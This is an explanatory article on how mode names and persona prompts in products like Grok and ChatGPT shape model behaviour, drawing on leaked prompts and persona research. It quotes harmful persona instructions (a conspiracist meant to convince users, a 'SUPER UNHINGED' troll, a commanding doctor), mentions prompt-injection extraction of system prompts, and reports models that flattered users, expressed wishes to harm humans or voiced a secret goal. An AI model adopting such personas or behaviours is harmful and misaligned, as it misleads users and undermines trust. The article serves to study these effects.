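# How mode names in system prompts change the way an AI model behaves

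## How a setting in a menu becomes text the model reads

Many AI assistants offer modes, which are settings with names such as "Professional", "Nerdy" or "Unhinged" that change how the assistant behaves. In many products, choosing a mode adds a passage to the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation for the model to read. Users usually do not see these instructions. The passage sometimes includes the mode's name, so a word that a designer picked for a menu becomes part of the model's instructions, and a word like "unhinged" has associations well beyond any one instruction.

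Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a voice feature that lets users choose a personality. Tech Dev Notes' *Voice* (2025), an unofficial listing of that menu, gives each personality's title, a short description and the prompt text behind it. For "Unhinged", the user sees that word and a line describing a vulgar, no-holds-barred character, while the model receives a longer passage in which "unhinged" occurs four times, twice in capitals. Two news reports partly support the listing. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's own website exposed prompts of this kind, and MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* quotes a line that also appears under "Unhinged" in the listing. Such modes were still available in January 2026, when Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media for families, warned that teenagers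 could easily reach Grok's "Conspiracy Mode".

### What the model does with the text

Given the beginning of a document, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

The model gets this ability from pre-training, in which it learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting human writing well requires some model of the people in it. In the paper's example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. A persona here is a consistent character expressed in the model's output, with traits, opinions and a manner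 of speaking.

A model that has only been pre-trained can serve as a crude assistant. The developer writes the opening of a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant", puts the user's question in the human's turn and lets the model write the Assistant's reply. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021, placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the real one. These samples made a helpful answer the likely continuation without changing the model.

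Developers then train the model further on dialogues of this form, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging inaccurate or harmful ones. This phase, called post-training, produces the Assistant persona, the helpful default character of a chat model. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the "AI assistant", their term for the whole deployed system, and argue that post-training mostly refines a character the model could already express.

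A mode prompt is all the text that choosing a mode adds to the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. If *s* is the standing system prompt, *m* the mode prompt and *c* the conversation so far, the trained model's reply comes from the distribution P(reply | *s*, *c*) without the mode and P(reply | *s*, *m*, *c*) with it. The model's parameters are identical in both cases, so the mode affects the reply only through the words of *m*. The model conditions on all of those words, including a title such as "Unhinged" that a designer may think of as a heading rather than an instruction.

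### From the menu to the reply

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because its code is public. The user types the command /personality and gets a menu with three options: pragmatic, friendly or none. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Personality System* that the program first checks whether the current model supports personalities. It fetches a record about the model from OpenAI's servers and hides the command if that record has no instructions template. The program keeps the user's choice in memory as a single word. The user can also set this word in a settings file, where OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* allows only the same three values.

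The program then replaces the word with a passage of instructions. A programmer's note from January 2026 in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex code, describes a test of this step. The test sets a personality and checks that the outgoing request contains a developer message (one from the application, not the user) with the personality text inside a labelled tag. GitCode's *Open Interpreter 的 Pragmatic 人格提示词*, a Chinese walkthrough, describes a closely similar mechanism in the coding agent Open Interpreter. There, the program sends the model an updated instruction if the user switches from friendly to pragmatic mid-conversation, but does not repeat it when nothing has changed. For some models, the base instructions already contain the personality text, so the program adds nothing.

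The program then sends the model the standing instructions, the personality text and the conversation as a single text, ending in a marker for the start of the Assistant's turn. The model continues from the marker, and the program displays the continuation as the reply.

The display label, the mode's name in the menu, may or may not appear in the text that replaces it. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers, has an example of each case. In its "Professional" example, the developer stores the prompt in a variable named professional_prompt and passes the contents, but not the variable's name, to the model as "instructions", along with a request to announce a $75 travel per diem. The prompt describes a "focused, formal, and exacting AI Agent" and never uses the word "professional". The model returned a finished company memo, with a subject line and a blank for the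 signature. The guide's "Efficient" prompt begins "You are a highly efficient AI assistant", so there the model does read the name. Asked for a tomato soup grocery list, it produced a bare list without a greeting or closing remark, both of which the prompt forbids. One sample reply from each prompt is not enough to show what the word "efficient" contributed beyond the instructions around it.

Settings can also change the prompt without adding a character. xAI publishes prompts for its Grok chat assistant as templates in Jinja, a language for writing text with conditional parts. The Grok 3 template reprinted in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025) includes a line about searching the web unless search is disabled, and a passage about remembering earlier conversations only if memory is on.

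The mode prompt can also conflict with other text the model reads. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's personalities warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override or weaken the personality the user picked. So two people with the same setting can have quite different text placed before their conversations.

### Ways of building a mode

Users can't tell from a menu entry how the designer built the mode. Of the five basic ways to build one, only the first two in the table put the mode's name in the text the model reads.

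| Construction | What the user's choice changes | Does the model read the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | Adds a line containing little but the name | Yes |
| Name with a description | Adds the name and an account of the wanted behaviour | Yes |
| Description without the name | Adds only the account of the behaviour | No |
| Different model or fine-tune | Sends the conversation to a model with other training | No |
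| Changed filter or sampling setting | Alters the software around the model | No |

When a prompt gives only a mode's name, the model must infer the meaning entirely from its associations with that name. None of the mode prompts above does this, but xAI's consumer FAQ (2025) comes close by suggesting that users could simply instruct Grok to be "fun" or "unhinged". There, the user supplies the word in the conversation, but the model gets just as little explanation of what it means.

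Most known personality prompts combine a name with a description. Examples include Grok's "Unhinged" and ChatGPT's "Nerdy", which OpenAI retired in March 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes the opening of the "Nerdy" prompt as "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." Mintlify's *GPT-5.1 Personalities* is an unofficial collection, but its "Nerdy" text matches OpenAI's quotation. Its "Cynical" prompt also calls the AI cynical in the first sentence. Its "Candid" prompt never uses the word "candid" and asks for an "eloquent, analytical, and gently provocative" conversationalist.

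Even when a prompt leaves out the mode's name, its description can evoke a character as readily as a name can, and sometimes a more specific one. Grok's "Motivation" personality, for example, has a harmless title, but its prompt asks for a motivational speaker in the style of David Goggins, a real person with a public manner and life story.

The last two constructions work without any new instructions. A fine-tune is a model that has had extra training, for example on thousands of sarcastic replies, so that sarcasm becomes its default. A filter is a separate program that blocks some requests or outputs, and a designer can make a mode "unfiltered" by loosening it. Sampling settings control how the software picks each token. The usual one is temperature, *T*. If the model gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the software picks it with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). A higher *T* therefore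 gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and a high enough *T* makes the replies erratic.

It can be hard to tell from outside how a mode is built. Tech Dev Notes lists an NSFW toggle (for sexual or otherwise explicit content) and a Kids toggle for Grok's voice feature. It lists them separately from the personalities and gives no prompt text for either, so they could be filters, extra lines in the prompt, or both. Designers also combine methods. OpenAI gave "Nerdy" a prompt and also rewarded replies in the nerdy style during training. Deleting the word "nerdy" from that prompt would not have removed the effects of the training.

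### The label, the prompt and the intention

The label in the menu may not accurately summarize the prompt, and the prompt may not accurately describe what the designer wanted.

The menu label for a mode can differ greatly from its prompt, as with Grok's "Gork". The listing includes it among the voices, with the description "Lazy Male", so a user might think they were choosing a sound. The prompt calls for a sarcastic troll who answers serious questions wrongly or with a joke, and it includes the order to be "SUPER UNHINGED", a loaded word that never appears in the menu. A prompt can also leave out the irony in a label. TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point* describes an early menu with an "Unlicensed Therapist", and the later listing has "Therapist" in quotation marks. Users may gather from these labels that the role is a joke, but the prompt in the listing opens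 with a plain "You are a therapist".

Other labels leave less room for this. Anthropic's Claude has preset styles such as "Formal" and "Concise". *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* describes "Formal" responses as clear and polished, and "Concise" responses as shorter and more direct. Unlike "Unhinged", which describes a kind of person, "Concise" describes a property of a reply.

Evidence of what designers intend must come mainly from their own statements. xAI warned users in May 2025 that an "unhinged" Grok may respond like an amateur stand-up comic and sometimes be objectionable, inappropriate and offensive. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also treats the persona prompts as intentional design choices. OpenAI states a narrower purpose. It assures users that choosing a personality changes only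 how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or the safety rules it follows. This describes what OpenAI intends, and measurement is needed to find out whether text about character can affect style alone.

### What counts as an off-target effect

An off-target effect is a change in behaviour that the mode's written instructions don't specify. Researchers can look for one by comparing the same model's replies to the same conversation with and without the mode prompt, then setting aside the differences that the instructions do specify.

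Behavior is off-target when it departs from the written text, because other people can check the text but not the designer's private hopes. Swearing and insults from Grok's "Unhinged" personality are therefore not off-target, however unpleasant, because vulgarity is required by the prompt. Gork's wrong answers are not off-target either. In the prompt for Grok's "Conspiracy" personality, the goal is to convince the user, while the menu description mentions only wild theories. A user it tries to convert has good reason to complain about the description, and perhaps about the whole product, but the model has followed its prompt.

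An off-target effect can also be harmless. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality became known for bringing up goblins. The prompt, as OpenAI quoted it, includes an instruction to use playful language but nothing about goblins. The habit therefore counts as off-target, even though OpenAI traced much of it to training.

The definition is hardest to apply when the name itself is in the prompt, as in "You are unhinged". It is more useful to count only the ordinary meaning of the word as requested, and not the other traits of the people whom writers tend to describe with it. "Unhinged" then covers wild and erratic talk, but not contempt for a particular ethnic group or worse arithmetic. If everything that anyone might associate with the word counted as requested, a mode built from a name alone could never have an off-target effect. Vague instructions also make it hard to tell what was requested. For example,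 the "Unhinged" prompt includes an instruction to give hot takes on everything, and it is debatable which opinions that leaves out.

Explaining a mode's behavior also requires the prompt that was in use at the time. In February 2025, Riley Goodside, an AI researcher, kept interrupting Grok's "Unhinged" voice with requests to yell louder. It screamed for 30 seconds, insulted him and hung up, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* also reports. Goodside had asked for the yelling, and the prompt in the September listing invites a fight, which would explain the insults. That prompt doesn't mention ending a call, but it is from seven months later, and the February version may have had a line about hanging up.

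## What leaked and published mode prompts say

Few companies publish the prompts behind their modes. The largest known set leaked by accident in August 2025, when the code of Grok's website exposed the prompts for its AI personas. iwirednews' *Grok cant decide if its therapist companion is a therapist or not* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, explains that anyone could read them by right-clicking on the site and choosing "View Page Source". 404 Media spotted them first, on 18 August according to the OECD's list of the coverage.

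The personas included a romantic companion, a doctor, a therapist, a loyal friend, a comedian and a conspiracy theorist. MediaPost and Social Media Today thought several of them were prototypes that xAI might never release, although Grok's voice feature had offered an "Unhinged" personality since at least February.

### The conspiracist and the comedian

xAI's prompt for the conspiracist describes a character with a loud, wild voice and theories about "anything and everything". The character spends its time on 4chan, an anonymous message board with a long record of racist and extremist posting. It also watches videos from Infowars, Alex Jones's conspiracy-theory outlet, and a lot of similar material on YouTube. Most people would call the character a lunatic, but it sincerely believes it is right. xAI then adds an ordinary product instruction to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions.

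The biography matters because xAI names hardly any theories. 404 Media mentions one that xAI wanted a persona to convince users of, that a secret global cabal controls the world. For others, the model has to draw on what it learned in training about people who spend their time on 4chan and Infowars. This makes it hard to sort the results into requested and unrequested behavior. xAI asked for theories about anything, so a false claim about vaccines counts as requested, and an antisemitic theory about bankers arguably does too. A racial slur in a conversation about growing tomatoes does not, although it fits the persona of a regular 4chan reader.

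The sincere belief could matter as much as the reading habits. An actor playing a crank can drop the part if someone in the audience gets frightened. In the passage that 404 Media quotes, xAI doesn't tell the model when it can do the same, so the model has to decide how to respond when a user believes the story and asks whether to stop taking a prescribed drug.

The version of the "unhinged" comedian prompt that Social Media Today reproduces gives the character no biography. In it, xAI asks for insane answers, demands in capitals that the model be "UNHINGED AND CRAZY", suggests two crude sexual ideas and ends with "WHATEVER IT TAKES TO SURPRISE THE HUMAN". The prompt includes the mode's name and sets a goal with no upper limit, leaving the model to choose how to surprise the user. An absurd image can surprise someone, but so can a slur or a false report that their bank has failed.

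*Grok Personas*, an unofficial collection, has a quite different prompt for the same comedian. The prompt describes "a wild, no-holds-barred comedian" in the spirit of George Carlin, Dave Chappelle and "a feral raccoon on bath salts", and the collection sums up the style as chaotic, savage and anti-woke. If that summary is accurate, xAI asked for jokes against progressive politics in this version. In the version in capitals, a consistent political slant would be an off-target effect, so a tester with the wrong text would misclassify the same joke.

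xAI may have kept a short set of prompts for voice and a longer one for typed chat. The short conspiracist prompt opens with a description of a voice, and the therapist also has a short and a long prompt. This is only a guess from the wording.

xAI also wrote some of these prompts in the style it wanted Grok to use. The "Loyal Friend" prompt opens with "u are Grok" and includes instructions to text casually in lowercase with little punctuation. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so the capitals and swearing in the comedian prompt probably affect the replies too, and they would still be there if the word "unhinged" were deleted.

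xAI had described the mode to users well before the leak. In January 2025, MediaPost's *xAI Launches Grok App, Teases 'Unhinged Mode'* quoted xAI, by way of TechCrunch, as saying that the mode was "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", like an amateur stand-up comic. By May, the wording in xAI's FAQ was softer, and offence had gone from being the purpose of the mode to being a possible result. The same FAQ compares a "fun" Grok to a funny uncle who juggles at the dinner table. xAI was writing for users there, but the comparison suggests that it expected a single adjective to call up a person.

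### The therapist and the doctor

Grok's website, like the voice menu, put "Therapist" in quotation marks. It also carried a notice that Grok is "not a therapist" and advice to seek professional help. But in the longer of the two prompts that iwirednews quotes, xAI calls Grok a mental health advocate and acknowledges that it is not a real licensed therapist, then in the same sentence requires it to "behave exactly like a real, compassionate therapist". The prompt also lists cognitive behavioural therapy, dialectical behaviour therapy and mindfulness as examples of proven techniques.

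The article connects the quotation marks with laws in Illinois and Nevada that prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. Whatever its reason, xAI showed users a disclaimer but gave the model a role to play.

If a user mentions harm to themselves or others, the prompt requires the model to give them immediate resources and encourage them to see a real therapist. Otherwise, the model must infer much of what acting "exactly like" a therapist involves. Real therapists promise confidentiality, for instance, so a model that imitates one faithfully might do the same, even though a court can demand the company's chat records. The article doesn't report Grok making such a promise.

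The doctor persona has a similar conflict between its label and its prompt. *Grok Personas* lists it as "Not a Doctor", but the prompt describes Grok as having "expertise in all medical fields". The collection also notes a disclaimer that Grok is no substitute for a real doctor. MediaPost quotes instructions for the doctor and therapist personas to be "COMMANDING and SMART" and to give the world's best medical advice. A patient could easily mistake a commanding tone for certainty, and none of the quoted lines cover what the model should do when it is unsure.

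Reassuring labels can also mislead. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that Grok used sexually violent language and explained dangerous ideas in detail with "Kids Mode" on. As with the Kids toggle in the voice menu, it is unclear whether a prompt or a filter was supposed to prevent this.

### ChatGPT's presets

OpenAI's presets are milder, and OpenAI has renamed some of them. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) quotes the announcement in which "Listener" became "Friendly" and "Robot" became "Efficient". OpenAI updated the presets at the same time, so a difference in the replies after "Robot" became "Efficient" could have come from either the new name or the update. The change could test the name's influence only if the name was in the prompt and nothing else had changed.

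The texts of "Candid" and "Cynical" come from Mintlify's unofficial collection, which only summarises "Friendly", "Professional", "Efficient" and "Quirky". The "Cynical" prompt describes the fuller character, one who helps people only because the job description says so, treats their requests as a personal inconvenience and is disappointed with the world, but secretly loves people. OpenAI also tells the model to write like a bright, well-educated teenager, never to start a sentence with "Ugh" or "Of course", and not to finish by offering more help.

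OpenAI allows "Cynical" to make jabs only about superficial or impersonal matters and asks it to show genuine care about medical problems, mental health and grief. The conspiracist prompt has no such limit in the parts 404 Media quotes. OpenAI's instructions still leave many subjects between the trivial and the serious unaddressed. They also call for an attitude as well as a tone of voice, and a person's attitude affects what they recommend. If someone asks "Cynical" whether to lend money to a brother, the model must infer how far the character's disappointment with humanity should affect the advice.

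The prompt for "Candid" differs noticeably from its menu description. The Daily Star's *How to customise ChatGPT's personality* gives that description as direct, honest feedback with clear next steps. The prompt doesn't mention next steps and describes someone more like an essayist, who is calm, often contemplative and dryly witty, and who prefers reasoning things out to asserting them.

The sample replies on OpenAI's help page fit the menu better than they fit the prompts. Asked what to do on a rainy day, "Candid" briskly tells the user to pick a lane. The "Professional" sample begins "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here", which is informal. OpenAI may have revised the prompts after someone copied them, or a person may have written the samples by hand.

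According to Mintlify, all the presets share a rule that keeps the personality out of documents for use elsewhere, such as emails, CVs and code comments, so a user of "Cynical" should not get a sarcastic job application. OpenAI also tells the model to follow its instructions without repeating their wording. Most of Grok's personas have a similar instruction, in which xAI describes the preceding text as part of the model's "second nature". A researcher who searched the replies for the mode's name could therefore miss its influence.

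The table sorts the prompts by their contents. "None quoted" means that no limit appears in the passages that journalists or collectors have reproduced.

| Prompt | Mode's name in it? | Behaviour asked for | Biography | Limits | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, conspiracist | Yes | Wild theories, suspicion, follow-up questions | Online habits, sincere belief | None quoted | Which theories; attitudes to groups of people |
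| Grok, unhinged comedian (short version) | Yes | Insane ideas, surprise | None | None quoted | Targets of the jokes; politics |
| Grok, therapist (long version) | Yes | Practical strategies from named therapies | A profession only | Refer users to help if they mention harm | Diagnosis; promises of confidentiality |
| Grok, doctor | Not in the quoted opening | Medical advice across all fields | Expertise only | Disclaimer about real doctors | How certain to sound |
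| Grok, loyal friend | Yes, as "friend" | Warm, sarcastic texting | None | None quoted | Whether to disagree with the user |
| ChatGPT, Candid | No | Dry wit, careful reasoning, no slang or emoji | A temperament only | Stays out of requested documents | Which assumptions to challenge |
| ChatGPT, Cynical | Yes | Sarcasm, indirect jabs, plain speech | A resented job, hidden affection | Care on sensitive subjects; stays out of requested documents | How bleak its advice should be |

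### The "Spicy" setting

A suggestive label proves very little without a prompt to examine. Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, has a "Spicy" setting, which in August 2025 was one of four options for turning a generated image into a video. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a letter that the group and other organisations sent to US authorities, quotes Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, who got topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used the tool, without specifically asking for nudity. RAINN's *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* quotes the same passage, so it isn't a second test. The letter also reports that in testing on 11 August the tool still made nude videos from images it had generated, but it doesn't say whether the testers had asked for nudity.

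Nothing xAI has said in these accounts shows how the "spicy" setting produces nudity. The setting may well put the word "spicy" in a prompt, and the model may have inferred the nudity from it, but the setting could also add an explicit request for nudity or work without any prompt text.

Some details in the letter make the word "spicy" a less likely explanation for the nudity. An xAI employee wrote, in a post since deleted, that the videos "have a spicy mode that can do nudity", so at least one person at the company knew of nudity as a feature. When the Consumer Federation of America and its co-signatories wrote the letter, the tool did not offer "Spicy" for real photos that users uploaded, which suggests that a rule in the surrounding software controlled when the setting could run. Nudity might not even be an off-target effect, but nobody outside xAI has the instructions needed to check.

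### How far to trust each text

The code of Grok's website is good evidence of what xAI had written, because xAI's site delivered it and several newsrooms could check it. It is weaker evidence of what the model received in a particular conversation, since a website can contain drafts and old versions alongside live prompts. The amount of press coverage adds little evidence, because most of the 18 articles OECD lists are about this one exposure. OECD's AI-generated summaries also differ on whether the personas had already caused harm or only could cause it.

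Most other leaked prompts come from users who write messages designed to make a chatbot repeat its instructions, a technique called prompt injection. System Prompts Leaks, a public collection that accepts contributions, lists this as the source of all its texts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* describes an early case in which people used the technique to discover that Microsoft had told its Bing chatbot to keep its internal name, "Sydney", secret.

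A prompt obtained this way is still a model's output, and the model may have paraphrased its instructions, skipped lines or filled gaps with plausible text. In the long therapist prompt, for example, *Grok Personas* has "AI therapist" where iwirednews has "AI mental health advocate". xAI may have changed the phrase after one copy was made, or one of the copies may be wrong. Anyone studying how the word "therapist" affects Grok would need to know which explanation is correct.

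An extracted text can also be a decoy. TechBriefly's *GPT 5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) reports that Hacker News users doubted an alleged GPT-5 prompt, partly because they questioned whether others could reproduce it and because a company could plant a false one.

An extracted prompt is much more credible if the company later publishes the same words, as OpenAI did with parts of the "Nerdy" prompt. Mintlify's collection also includes sentences that OpenAI left out of its quotation, so the collector did not just copy OpenAI's post. This makes the "Candid" and "Cynical" texts more credible too, though it does not prove they are authentic.

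Companies sometimes confirm that a system prompt caused problems without confirming its leaked text. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the launch system message "had unintended behavior effects". *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares versions that a user extracted before and after the first fix. The earlier version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. That instruction is a plausible cause of the flattery, but McLaughlin did not identify it, and the comparison alone cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in the update.

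Companies' own publications are the best source for the wording of prompts, but they can be incomplete. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* lists xAI and Anthropic among the few major companies it checked that had published their prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub after an unauthorised change in May 2025 led Grok to post about "white genocide" unprompted. But prompt lines from Grok's July 2025 failure are missing from xAI's published history.

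Even a complete mode prompt may be only part of the instructions the model receives. Willison (2025) found signs that GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt even when developers supply their own.

A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is the weakest evidence. Willison complains that chatbots are very bad at answering questions about themselves, which does not surprise him because their training data is older than the current version of the product. A model has its instructions in its input, but if a user asks whether they contain the word "unhinged", its answer is still only a likely continuation of the conversation. Asking it to score a leaked text against its real prompt has the same weakness. A better test is whether identical wording comes back in fresh conversations, from different accounts and in response to different questions, although a planted decoy could also pass it.

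## Why one word can bring in a whole character

The prompts behind Grok's and ChatGPT's modes leave many aspects of the model's behaviour unspecified. The persona selection model, a theory that Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, offers an explanation of where the unspecified behaviour comes from.

The theory treats the Assistant as one of many characters that a language model can simulate, alongside real people, fictional people and other AI systems. Marks and colleagues, who credit the idea to earlier writers, compare the model to an author who has to understand the psychology of a story's characters. They recommend predicting what a chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant character would do.

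A mode prompt is then like a note to the author about that character. If a novelist introduces a man as unhinged, readers expect him to talk strangely, but they also wouldn't be surprised if he drove too fast or distrusted his doctor. Writers in pre-training text often describe a person in a word or two and then show how that person acts, so a model can learn which traits tend to go with the word. When a model is given some of a character's traits, it tends to show others that go with them, which is called persona generalisation.

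### A mode name as evidence

Marks and colleagues discuss a view of training as something like Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Each training example favours the kinds of character who would have produced it. The same rule extends naturally to prompts:

P(persona | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | persona) × P(persona)

P(persona) is the prior, the weight that the trained model gives each character before it reads the mode prompt. Post-training puts most of this weight on the helpful Assistant. P(prompt | persona) is the likelihood, or how well those words would fit a text in which that character goes on to speak. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each product by their sum, which makes the weights add up to 1. Behaviour is then an average over the characters:

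P(behaviour | prompt) = Σ P(behaviour | persona) × P(persona | prompt)

The table gives an example, with invented numbers, of a model that can express only three characters. The characters differ in how often they insult the user.

| Persona | Prior | Replies that insult | Likelihood of "unfiltered" | Weight after "unfiltered" | Likelihood of "plain-spoken" | Weight after "plain-spoken" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
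| Careful assistant | 0.90 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Blunt expert | 0.08 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Shock comic | 0.02 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With no mode, the expected rate of insults is 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 80%, or 2.4%. For "unfiltered", the products of prior and likelihood are 0.009, 0.008 and 0.012. Dividing each by their sum, 0.029, gives the weights in the table, and the expected rate rises to about 36%. A designer who chose the word to get fewer disclaimers would also get about fifteen times as many insults. With "plain-spoken", the rate would be about 4.6%.

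Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. "Unfiltered" fits the comic sixty times as well as the careful assistant, so it raises the odds of comic to assistant from 1:45 to 4:3. "Plain-spoken" fits both equally well, so their odds stay at 1:45, and most of the small rise in insults comes from the blunt expert.

The effect also depends on the priors. If heavier post-training had left the three characters with priors of 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002, the word "unfiltered" would produce insults in about 9% of replies instead of 36%. But the rate without the mode would be only 0.24%, so testing the default assistant would give even less warning of what the word could do.

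Two users of the same mode could also come away with very different impressions of it, because the 36% average combines two quite different kinds of conversation. An insult in the first reply is strong evidence for the comic. It raises the comic's weight to 0.92 and the chance of an insult in the next reply to about 75%. If the first reply is civil, that chance falls to about 14%. Marks and colleagues note a similar tendency in real models, where a reply that starts by agreeing to a harmful request usually goes on to comply.

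A description adds evidence to the calculation. Suppose the designer follows "unfiltered" with a request for courtesy, which has likelihoods of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.01 under the three characters, respectively. If we treat the two pieces of text as independent evidence, the chance of insults falls to about 4%. The style of the prompt is also evidence.

In the formula, the prompt affects behaviour only by changing which character is likely. This is a simplification, because a line such as "never insult the user" presumably also works directly, as an instruction that any of the three characters might follow.

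### The evidence for persona selection

Most of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from training, not from prompts. In one experiment they describe, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. In another, a model that had learned to use archaic bird names also claimed that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the late 19th century.

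Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would have written the training examples. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses obsolete bird names is more likely to be living in the 1800s. Training on the examples makes the Assistant more like that person, including in ways the examples don't show.

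This explanation came after the results, which weakens it. If the model had stayed friendly after learning to write insecure code, a supporter of the theory could have said that most people who write such code are careless, not malicious. The evidence from the bird names is harder to dismiss this way because few modern writers use them.

In a follow-up to the coding experiment, researchers trained on the same insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for it explicitly, and the model no longer became broadly malicious. Those few words of context made the code evidence of a character that follows instructions rather than one with bad intent.

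In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, the name was enough to make it reply in German, although the training text contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. The word "unhinged" has many more associations than the single one invented for "Pangolin", and the model picked them up from human writing.

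Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers had no reason to train. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 an ordinary question but wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, ending with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of rogue AIs in apocalyptic fiction, so half a sentence was enough to bring in a familiar villain and its motive. In its plain-language summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic describes human-like behaviour as the default and adds that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

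Studies of models' internal activity also support this. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that tests for emotional content work as well on pre-trained models as on their post-trained versions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in activation space linked to character traits form early in pre-training and can still steer the finished model.

### Where its authors are unsure

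Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the theory covers. Some errors look unlike anything a person would do, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and then confirming it in the next line. They attribute these errors to the model portraying the Assistant badly. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any behaviour that fits no character could count as a poor portrayal.

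They also found the Assistant's preferences in text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, and cut the message off just before the result. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pre-trained model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%.

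One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes, including other characters' lines. If so, a mode would never completely replace the Assistant, and "Unhinged" would keep some of the Assistant's preferences. Another is that the model itself has acquired preferences that don't come from any character. They don't think the evidence settles the question, and they expect that much larger amounts of post-training could make the theory less useful.

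Post-training also seems to strengthen some persona effects and weaken others, rather than scaling them all equally. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares the effects of 57 personal attributes on three tasks, before and after training. The effects generally kept their direction, as one would expect if training refines characters that already exist, but their average size changed to between 0.76 and 4.96 times the original, depending on the models compared. In OLMo-3, one stage of training strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, yet the gender contrasts shrank in all three tasks. So a developer who finds that training has weakened one side effect of a mode can't assume that it has weakened the others.

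### Bees, crows and borrowed habits

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes the closest experiment to a mode name bringing in unrequested habits. A team from the research group Truthful AI planted odd, harmless habits in a model so that they could tell which character each habit came from.

The team generated stories of 500 to 1,000 words in which one person asks another for help. The helper is polite and useful in 4,000 of them and dismissive in another 4,000. In half of each set, the person asking for help tells the helper not to do something, and the helper starts talking about bees if helpful or crows if dismissive. The team fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, a language model from China, on all 8,000 stories. They also ran the experiment with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

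They then tested the model in ordinary chats about things like planning a barbecue or caring for a puppy. Another AI model played the user, talked to the Assistant for two turns and then told it not to do something. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' animal in about 10%.

The team calls this the affinity effect, because the Assistant takes more from characters who resemble it. They also found it with four other kinds of rival. It was weakest when the rival was a polite person seeking help, with rates of about 30% for the helper's habit and 20% for the help-seeker's. It also appeared when rudeness was the trigger and the habits were talking like a pirate or like Shakespeare. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, showed the effect too, though at lower rates.

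Next, the team gave the fine-tuned models a system prompt describing a dismissive assistant who resents being asked and wants the conversation to end as soon as possible. The prompt didn't mention animals, but the models switched to favouring the dismissive characters' animal. In models that had learned from sarcastic rivals, the same prompt brought out the sarcastic characters' habit, so the persona in the prompt only had to roughly resemble the characters from training.

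That prompt is several sentences long, but the sarcasm prompt, which also reversed the preference, is a single sentence specifying "a highly sarcastic, eye rolling style". It is the closest the team came to testing a bare label. Prompts for a saboteur and for a chatty equal had weaker effects, mostly suppressing the helpful characters' habit without bringing in much of the rival's.

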